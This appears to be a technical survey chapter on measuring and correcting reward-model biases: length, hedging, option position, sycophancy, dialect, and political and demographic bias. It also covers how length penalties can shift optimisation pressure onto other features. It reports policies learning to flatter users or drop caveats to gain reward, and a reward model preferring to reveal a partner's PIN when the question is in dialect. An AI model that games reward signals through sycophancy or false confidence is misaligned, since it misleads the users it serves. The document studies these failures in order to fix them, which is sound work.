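The confidence interval accounts for variation between questions but not between wordings. A reward model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" might treat "the evidence is mixed" differently, so a developer should try several phrasings. Testing many features also produces false positives. If twenty features have no effect, about one will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

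### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each GSM8K problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing their final answers. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct solution has been expanded.

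| Reward model | Short correct answer ranked higher | Long correct answer ranked higher | Correlation of score and length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, to not far above chance, when the correct answer was made long. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to overcorrection by the models' developers, who had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Some of the drop could also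 come from the long versions themselves, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote them may have added mistakes or confusing steps.

The last column shows why a controlled test is needed. Across RewardBench 2 answers, all five models gave longer answers higher scores, including the four that penalised length in the mathematics test. Longer answers to ordinary questions may be better, or the bias may differ between mathematics and chat. A developer who looked only at the correlation might add a length penalty to a model that already penalises length on some tasks.

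Correlations are also misleading when they combine different prompts, because some prompts lead to answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts from AlpacaEval. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value across all answers, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for GRPO and best-of-N, which only compare answers to the same prompt. This correlation was slightly negative for the AllenAI model and slightly positive for the other four.

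### Hedging and stated confidence

The hedging test uses multiple-choice questions from four sources: GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU, PlausibleQA and BigBench. Each answer appears in a direct form, "The answer is 42", and a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42." Fein and colleagues state the ranking they expect from an unbiased model that is capable of the task:

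$$r(\text{correct})\ \ge\ r(\text{correct, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong})$$

The reward models ranked the correct answer above a direct wrong answer less often when the correct answer was hedged. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On GSM8K, the leading Skywork model ranked the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

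The models mostly failed the last part of the ranking too. When both versions were wrong, the leading Skywork model scored the hedged one higher on only 2.4% of MMLU questions. The only exception among the twenty combinations of model and dataset was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

A preference for direct answers would be less worrying if it were limited to questions the reward model can answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by separating the questions each model got right without any hedging from those it got wrong. On MMLU, the leading model preferred the direct form of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong, so its preference barely depended on whether it could identify the answer.

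A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which label scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would score higher confidence better on the questions it can answer. The rank correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's correctness (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.35 for the leading Skywork model, 0.27 for the AllenAI model and close to zero for the DeBERTa model.

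This bias could cause harm when a model gives advice. A careful reply about the father's diabetes has to include the caveat that some decisions depend on test results, and a reward model that penalises uncertainty creates an incentive for the policy to omit it. The test doesn't measure this directly, because its hedge expresses general doubt about a one-line answer, while the diabetes caveat gives the reader useful information.

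### Position in a list of options

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't favour whichever answer comes first in a comparison, as a pairwise judge can. But its score can still depend on where the correct option appears in a user's multiple-choice question. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured accuracy at each one. A model without this bias would be equally accurate at all four.

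They report the standard deviation of the four accuracies. A model that was right 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time at the four positions would have a standard deviation of 11.2 points. They summarise the deviations as 2 to 28%, but their detailed results range from 0.8 points, for the leading Skywork model on MMLU, to 27.7 points, for the DeBERTa model on GSM8K. Even the newer models had deviations of 7.6 to 17.2 points on GSM8K.

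The bias remained when the options had no letters. When the question listed them in a sentence ("The answer is either 12, 15, 18, or 21"), the leading Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between the first and last positions on GSM8K, but not at all on BigBench. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that shows no bias on one subject is unbiased on another. The newer models generally favoured the first option, while the DeBERTa model favoured the last.

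### Agreement with a mistaken user

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues add a sentence such as "I think the answer is 15" to the question and check whether the reward model now scores 15 highest. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion, because a model that already ranked 15 first, wrongly, might do so again regardless of what the user says. If the model ranks 18, the correct answer, first without the user's opinion and 15 first with it, the opinion is the likely cause.

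Suppose, again using invented counts, that a reward model ranks the correct answer higher on 500 of 738 PlausibleQA questions without a suggestion. The developer then adds a wrong suggestion from the user to those 500, and the model ranks the user's wrong answer higher on 150. The rate is 150/500, or 30%. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/500}$, or 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 26% to 34%. Dividing by all 738 questions would give a misleading 20%, because the model already ranked the other 238 incorrectly without a suggestion.

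| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user (ideally 0%) | Sides with a correct user (ideally 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The 95% intervals extend at most 0.9 points from each rate, so the differences between models are far larger than sampling error. Each of the five models agreed with a wrong user on a large share of the questions it could answer.

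The DeBERTa model's two rates should be interpreted differently from the others, because it chose the correct answer just 60% of the time even when the user stated it. The user's statement should only have reinforced a correct ranking. Some of the model's original rankings were probably lucky guesses, which the filter can't detect, and almost any change to the prompt might have reversed them. The AllenAI model followed the user more clearly, agreeing with correct users nearly always and with wrong ones more than half the time.

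Following the user sometimes helps. On questions that the AllenAI model got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. How often models agreed with wrong users also varied by dataset, from 11.7% on PlausibleQA to 51.0% on GSM8K for the leading Skywork model.

These results strengthen the earlier evidence from Shapira and colleagues, who had a model write answers that either agreed with the user or corrected them, but those answers could also differ in tone or length. In this test, the options stay the same and only the user's opinion changes, so an encouraging style can't explain the shift. The test covers only explicit agreement about facts and would not detect a reward model that favours excessive praise for a bad poem.

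### The style of particular language models

A reward model might also favour text that reads like the output of a particular language model, perhaps because that model wrote many of the preferred answers in its training data. Measuring this is harder because no one can list everything that makes up a model's style. Fein and colleagues use the probability that a language model assigns to an answer. For model $m$, they compute

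$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

and subtract the median of the same quantity over a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by bytes (units of stored text) makes models comparable even though they split text into tokens differently. Subtracting the panel's median is necessary because every model assigns high probability to ordinary phrases. For example, if an answer's log-probability per byte is −0.50 under one Qwen model and the panel's median is −0.56, the difference of 0.06 means the text is more typical of that Qwen model than of the others.

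The researchers computed this measure for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 answers to real user prompts and correlated it with each reward model's scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had at least one near or above 0.2. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The smallest Skywork model had the 0.37 correlation, which was the strongest overall.

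Not all the reward models favoured the language model they were built on. The correlation with the base model was 0.19 for the leading Skywork model and 0.11 for the AllenAI model, but 0.06 and −0.05 for the two models built on Qwen3.

Fein and colleagues describe these results as style contaminating the reward. The evidence is weaker than in their other tests because they did not hold the content fixed. Answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be more helpful than answers typical of an older Llama 2 model, in which case part of the correlation reflects helpfulness rather than style. A stricter test would compare the scores when several models express the same content.

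### Testing open-ended answers

Apart from the style measure, these tests use questions with known answers. This makes it easy to say what an unbiased model should do, but essays and advice have no answer key. Fein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

One alternative is to divide existing preference pairs by a feature of the preferred answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) did this with the original RewardBench. The reward model FsfairX agreed with the benchmark on 95.1% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. It agreed on 90.8% of pairs when the preferred answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer.

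Another reward model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the two groups of pairs, so the pairs with a shorter preferred answer aren't harder for every model. FsfairX's gap therefore probably reflects some preference about style rather than a difference in difficulty. The comparison can't show which preference, because longer answers also tend to have more paragraphs and formatting.

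A more direct method is to score pairs of responses with the same content rewritten in two styles, like those suggested earlier for label collection. But language models rarely change only what they were asked to change when they rewrite a response. They also correct spelling and tidy formatting, so the difference in scores reflects all these changes together.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting twice. Their Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator first rewrites an answer $y$ to switch the feature, which gives $y'$, and then rewrites $y'$ to switch it back, which gives $y''$. The estimate uses only the two rewrites. For an answer that originally had the feature, it is

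$$r(x,y'')-r(x,y')$$

and for an answer that lacked it, the sign is reversed. Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so both should have its corrected spelling and tidy formatting.

The researchers tested this on a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel, which created a misleading correlation between the opening vowel and the errors. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When the review was rewritten again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

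| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect of a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) | −2.0 |
| Second and first rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) | 0 |

The single-rewrite estimate wrongly attributes the effect of the typing errors to the vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate is correct. Over the whole set of reviews, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero as Reber and colleagues added more errors, but the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the two groups moved further from zero.

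For several leading reward models, including FsfairX, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from the way earlier evaluations measured it. By RATE's estimate, a later model designed partly to remove FsfairX's length bias improved less than it first appeared to. It may also have started to penalise complexity.

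Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the correct average, assuming that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score independently of the feature. Correcting spelling fits both assumptions well, but changing a reply's confidence may not. For example, if the rewriter removes medical warnings when it makes a reply more confident and adds them when it makes one more hesitant, the two rewrites differ in warnings as well as tone, and the error remains.

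Length is difficult for the same reason, since a longer version often adds examples and a shorter one drops them. The developer has to decide whether that extra detail counts as part of the feature being tested and write the instructions accordingly. An unbiased reward model should give a response roughly the same score after it is rewritten with the instruction "make this longer without adding information", but the score need not stay the same if the instruction is "explain this more fully".

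The effect of length can also depend on the starting point, because lengthening a short answer may raise the score more than shortening a long one lowers it. RATE estimates these two effects separately. If a policy currently writes short answers, the effect of lengthening them better predicts what training will encourage at first.

Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. Comparing the scores of the original reviews with those of the second rewrites shows whether the rewriter had side effects, but not whether they cancel out, so someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites to judge that. RATE also doesn't show how far a policy would exploit the measured effect.

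### Dialect

Tests for dialect bias show how much an imperfect rewrite can matter. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared African American Language with what they call White Mainstream English. They took 2,985 examples from RewardBench, removed those about code, and used rule-based programs to convert the prompts and answers of the remaining 1,843 into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested agreed with the benchmark less often on the converted text. The average drop was 4 percentage points and the largest was 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models after correction for multiple tests.

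One change in ranking clearly favored the worse response. A reward model preferred a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it preferred an answer that gave a number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Mire and colleagues also scored the two versions of each answer directly. On the converted text, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They then repeated the comparison with 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets with mainstream rewrites. On these, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American Language.

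The conversion could explain part of this difference. In an earlier study, students who speak African American Language rated one conversion program's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward text as well as dialect. The human-written pairs avoid this problem but introduce another, because the researchers had to score tweets as replies to an empty prompt. The results are therefore stronger evidence that dialect affects scores than they are that reward models consistently prefer one variety of English.

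*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) supports this more cautious reading. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to a reasoning problem stated in either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). A model that scored only meaning would give both the same score. Eight of the ten showed a significant gap, but its direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with the standard version for algorithm problems and with the AAVE version for logic and planning. No task's effect exceeded 0.25 standard deviations.

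Yang's test changes the dialect of the prompt and keeps the answer the same. If the dialect shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt equally, GRPO training is unaffected. The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured is more serious for training, because the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt less reliably when people write in this dialect.

Yang also scored single tokens as replies to the one-word question that Christian and colleagues had used to compare model families. Tokens found only in dialect text scored higher on average than tokens found only in standard text, but the reverse was true of full problems in some tasks. A test on single tokens can therefore get the direction of a bias wrong for longer text.

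### Social groups and political values

A reward model can also be biased by whom an answer appears to come from or describe. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), Kumar, He and colleagues added short prefixes with demographic identifiers to candidate answers and measured how the reward model's preferences changed. They found racial and gender bias in reward models trained on a variety of open preference datasets. The bias appeared with every model architecture they tried, which suggests that it came from the data. Adding an identifier such as gender or race to an otherwise identical answer should not change its ranking when the identifier is irrelevant to the question.

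Political values are harder to test because the two statements in a pair have to make different claims. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) uses matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. All the open reward models it tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained reward models only on data about truthfulness. The left lean remained in 11 of 12 cases, even after they excluded the explicitly political content they found in the data. Larger models usually leaned further left.

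A reward model should score paired statements equally only if they are equally well supported. If one statement fits the facts better, a model that tracks accuracy should score it higher, so some of the gap may come from accuracy rather than political preference. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by having people with different political views check the pairs for factual claims, and by reporting results for value statements separately.

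## Correcting a known bias without creating another

When a test shows that a reward model overrates some feature, a developer can adjust the scores, edit the model, or retrain it. Most published repairs reduce the bias on the answers used to test them. A policy's behavior after training on the repaired reward is harder to predict, because training that used to make answers longer may now change them in some other way.

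### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest repair charges a fixed price for length:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer. Shinoda and colleagues used $\alpha=0.001$, so an extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by one point. They compared this penalty with a more flexible correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the average score at each length by local regression and subtracts it. They also tested their own method, described below, which replaces the activations of selected neurons. The table gives accuracies for the reward model FsfairX. The first two numeric columns divide RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter than the rejected one.

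| Repair | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron replacement | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The penalty improved accuracy where the better answer was short or plain and reduced it where the better answer was long or heavily formatted. Local regression had a much larger effect on RM-Bench, turning a strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones, yet average accuracy stayed at 71.3%. On RewardBench as a whole, local regression looked like the best of the three, with 90.1% accuracy compared with 86.7% for the unmodified model.

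The trade-off also appeared in trained policies. Shinoda and colleagues used each version of FsfairX to label preference pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The length penalty made the policy's answers about a fifth shorter. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 44.0%, but its unadjusted win rate fell from 49.7% to 46.9%.

Applying a fixed penalty for length also means assuming that every reward model overrates length by the same amount on every task. In the earlier length test, four of the five models already scored long, correct mathematics solutions too low, and a penalty would make that worse.

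### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues instead remove the bias from $h$, the reward model's internal representation of the answer. They collect correct answers in a short and a long version, average $h$ over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. At scoring time they take out the part of $h$ that lies along it:

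$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, $h'$ has no component along $p$. For example, if $h=(3,1)$ and $p=(0.6,0.8)$, then $p\cdot h=2.6$ and $h'=(1.44,-1.08)$, which is perpendicular to $p$. To correct several biases at once, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to one another.

When the score is a weighted sum $u\cdot h$, the new score is

$$u\cdot h'=u\cdot h-\alpha\,(u\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

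The repair is therefore also a penalty, but on length as the reward model represents it, and the model's own weights determine how large it is. Verbose answers lose points if the model rewards verbosity ($u\cdot p$ is positive) and gain points if it penalises verbosity ($u\cdot p$ is negative), so one procedure can correct both errors.

The correction used a direction learned only from mathematics solutions, yet it reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older DeBERTa model. In the leading Skywork model, which had penalised length in mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. Fein and colleagues regard this increase as the intended effect. But the model's scores already rose with length on RewardBench 2's general prompts, so a correction learned from mathematics may have pushed them the wrong way.

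The length repair lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Applying the length, position and hedging repairs together also gave 69.3%, and the hedging repair alone left accuracy at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues report that none of the repairs lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. That margin is about as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the measured loss of 0.8 points is more informative than their test.

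The right correction strength $\alpha$ depends on the model. One experiment repeated the confidence-label test after removing the directions associated with stated confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3, the correlation between label and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha=1$ but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha=1.5$. For the leading Skywork model, the correlation was 0.35 at $\alpha=0.5$ but only 0.13 at $\alpha=1$, presumably because the correction removed some useful information about confidence.

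When Fein and colleagues applied the method to sycophancy, they couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other problem. In the reward model's representation, the signal for agreement overlaps with signals for quality, so removing the agreement signal also removes some of the information about quality.

They also tested the length repair in best-of-N sampling with 64 answers per prompt. For AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from its prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. The average magnitude of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

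### Replacing neurons at scoring time

For CIRM, the neuron replacement in the first table, Shinoda and colleagues measure five features on 500 RewardBench examples: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they find the neurons throughout the network whose activations correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively. When the model scores a new answer, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values, so that the neurons no longer carry information about the answer's style. Most of these neurons were in the early layers.

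The researchers emphasise that this avoids the trade-off between long and short answers, but it had little effect on FsfairX, whose accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The selection procedure had chosen about 1,900 of that model's 2.2 million neurons. For GRM, a smaller reward model, it chose about 21,000 of 1.2 million. GRM's hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while its easy accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

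Repairing GRM raised the unadjusted win rate of a Llama policy trained on its labels from 47.5% to 50.1%, and the length-adjusted rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model led to similar rates, 49.6% and 40.6%. But for a Gemma policy, the repair slightly lowered the unadjusted win rate.

### Choosing the correction for each dataset

All these methods require the developer to say in advance which bias to remove. *BIASREDUCER*, by Liu and colleagues, prepares a set of corrections and then chooses among them for each new dataset. Each correction changes only the reward model's final weights $u$:

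$$u'=u-\lambda\,\frac{u\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

If $C$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, this changes every score by the same amount as the projection of Fein and colleagues. The new part is how the method finds the direction, the strength and the feature:

1. Train an encoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers so that one of its outputs tracks each named feature. Word counts and deliberately lengthened or shortened answers, for example, teach it to recognise length.
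2. For each feature, compute the direction $C$ in which the reward model's representation varies with that output.
3. On held-out preference pairs, choose the strength that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy by more than a set budget.
4. On a new dataset, rank the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each correction would change the scores. Apply the highest-ranked corrections, up to four by default.

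The last step needs answers and scores but no preference labels. In 89% of trials, using 100 examples per subset led to the same selection as using the full data.

Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench's hard split (from 52.5% to 60.8%), 18.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict (from 32.8% to 50.8%) and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench (from 67.0% to 73.9%). The better of two retraining methods gained 4.2 to 4.8 points on each. A reward model that had come to prefer short, plain answers would also improve on the first two sets, so those gains don't rule out overcorrection.

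The test on trained policies therefore matters more. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train one policy with the original RM-Mistral-7B and another with the repaired version, then had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the policies' answers.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
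| Qwen3-4B | Repaired | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Repaired | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies were less verbose and less sycophantic than with the original reward, and their judged quality did not drop. However, RM-Mistral-7B had gained more from the repair than any other model on two of the three sets, including 36 points on the Arena pairs, and a reward model with a milder bias has less to gain.

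### Training the bias out

Retraining costs more than editing, but it can deal with biases that no single direction captures. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose a training method called DIR that works with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In outline, it maximises

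$$I(\text{score};\text{preference})-\gamma\,I(\text{score};\text{biased feature})$$

where $\gamma$ sets the importance of the second term. The reward model learns to predict people's choices while its scores reveal as little as possible about, say, length.

Mutual information detects dependence that correlation misses. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are equally common, and a reward model gives a bonus of 1 to only the 200-word answers. The correlation between length and bonus is zero, so a correction based on a straight line would remove nothing. But length determines the bonus, and their mutual information is 0.64 nats.

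Li and colleagues tested the method on length, sycophancy and formatting. They report that it reduced all three biases and that policies trained on the resulting rewards did better on a range of benchmarks. The method still depends on the developer's choice of features. If longer answers are often better because they contain more information, a score that carries no information about length must also lose some information about quality.

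### Constraining the signs of an interpretable reward

When the reward is a weighted sum of named behaviours, a developer can forbid certain errors. Gaebler and colleagues found that labels from Gemma produced a positive weight on sycophancy, so they fitted a second version of their reward in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The labels still determine the size of each weight. Two items on liberal and conservative argument have no constraint, since neither a positive nor a negative weight would be an error.

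A constraint alone can only reduce the weight on sycophancy to zero, which removes the incentive to flatter but does not discourage flattery. The researchers' hand-set penalties did discourage it, including on types of text left out of training. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave flattering answers low sycophancy scores.

Gaebler and colleagues also checked for side effects. Changing the weights on political argument left harmfulness fairly stable, but raising the weight on helpfulness made some policies more liberal, especially Gemma's. General knowledge and instruction-following changed little across the settings, though some trained policies scored below their starting models. They warn that a behaviour missing from the rubric could still become a proxy, and imitating answers from a fixed pool is a weak test for such gaps.

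### When the pressure moves to another feature

Suppose a reward model gives 0.4 points for a correct answer, 0.6 for a long one and 0.5 for a confident one. The policy can write three answers to a question:

| Answer | Original score | Score without the length term |
|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged, correct | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short, hedged, correct | 0.4 | 0.4 |

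The original reward favors a correct answer, but only because that answer is long. Without the length term, the wrong answer scores highest. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal trained policy gives the wrong answer 0.7% of the time with the length term and 58% of the time without it. Removing less than 0.5 of the 0.6 points would have been safer, because the long correct answer would still score highest.

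A test of the repaired reward model could easily miss a new bias. Long and short versions of the same answer now score the same, so the length bias is gone, and accuracy may even improve. Suppose an audit set has two pairs of answers. In the first, the correct answer is long and the wrong one is short, and both are hedged. In the second, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long, and both are confident. The original reward model gets only the first pair right, and the repaired one gets both.

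Lamparth and colleagues call this shift reward bias substitution and produced it in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was the leading Skywork model's score minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and used four random seeds for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
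|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form questions) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, and there was no detectable change in sycophancy.

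Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds tokens. The reward model also already preferred answers without such phrases. Less hedging may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, though. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and shorter answers may also leave a small model less room to recall a fact.

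Length can also correlate with flattery. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour taking the user's side, although the GRPO runs showed no such effect.

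### The possible outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the repaired reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any irrelevant feature changed other than the one the repair targets.

| True quality | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
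| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two causes that call for different responses. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one will do better, or the feature it targets may carry real information about quality, in which case even a weak correction can do harm. A developer can tell these apart by applying the correction at several strengths and measuring the trained policy's quality at each.

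A worked example shows what decides the outcome. Suppose that length, confidence and quality each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 among the starting policy's answers, and that the reward is $a$ times length plus $b$ times confidence plus $w$ times quality. Training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. If the developer then removes the length term, the average confidence and the true reward change by

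$$-\frac{a\,\rho_{LC}}{\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{a\,w\,\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation of length with confidence, and $\rho_{LQ}$ its correlation with quality. With $a=0.6$, $w=0.4$ and $\beta=1$, suppose the policy's longer answers tend to be less confident ($\rho_{LC}=-0.5$) and somewhat better ($\rho_{LQ}=0.3$). Removing the length term then raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers the true reward by 0.07. If longer answers were worse and no more or less confident than short ones, the same repair would be a complete success.

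### Why an audit set cannot settle the matter

Both correlations in the example describe the starting policy's answers, and a test on some other fixed set of answers measures neither. Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They hold the audit set, the reward model, the repair, the true reward and $\beta$ fixed, and show that changing only the starting policy can produce a successful repair, a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. Any score computed from the audit set, whether ranking accuracy, win rate or correlation with length, is identical in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every audit answer.

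A second theorem states that an evaluator can always identify the outcome if they also have the answers of the policies trained before and after the repair, the true quality of those answers, and a list of irrelevant features to measure. This is nearly true by definition, since these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to measure.

The theorems assume that training reaches the ideal KL-regularised policy and that rewards and features are bounded. They also assume that no feature duplicates the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. Real text satisfies the last condition only roughly. For example, a five-word answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks.

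The first theorem applies when the audit answers do not come from the policy the developer will train, as in public benchmarks. If they do come from that policy, the developer can reweight them with the tilt formula to estimate which answers training would favour. Best-of-N is a practical version of this. Under strong optimisation, though, the answers that training would favour most may be too rare to appear in the sample.

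Rankings also don't show changes of scale. Removing a large length term can shrink the differences between all scores, so the policy moves less at the same $\beta$. A developer might mistake this weaker optimisation for a corrected bias. GRPO removes most of this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but plain KL-regularised training does not.

### Thirty published repairs

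Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, and none had enough reported evidence to establish a successful repair. With five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting. Evaluations of another twelve found better quality in the trained or selected answers but did not report changes in a stated list of other irrelevant features. Evaluations of the remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality. None of the evaluations measured the policy's confidence, although correcting length bias is likely to affect it.

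For two of the five methods, the decline appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them with best-of-N. One was Huang and colleagues' local regression, which reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 with all prompts pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. The regression had treated differences between prompts as an effect of length, so it subtracted too much within each prompt.

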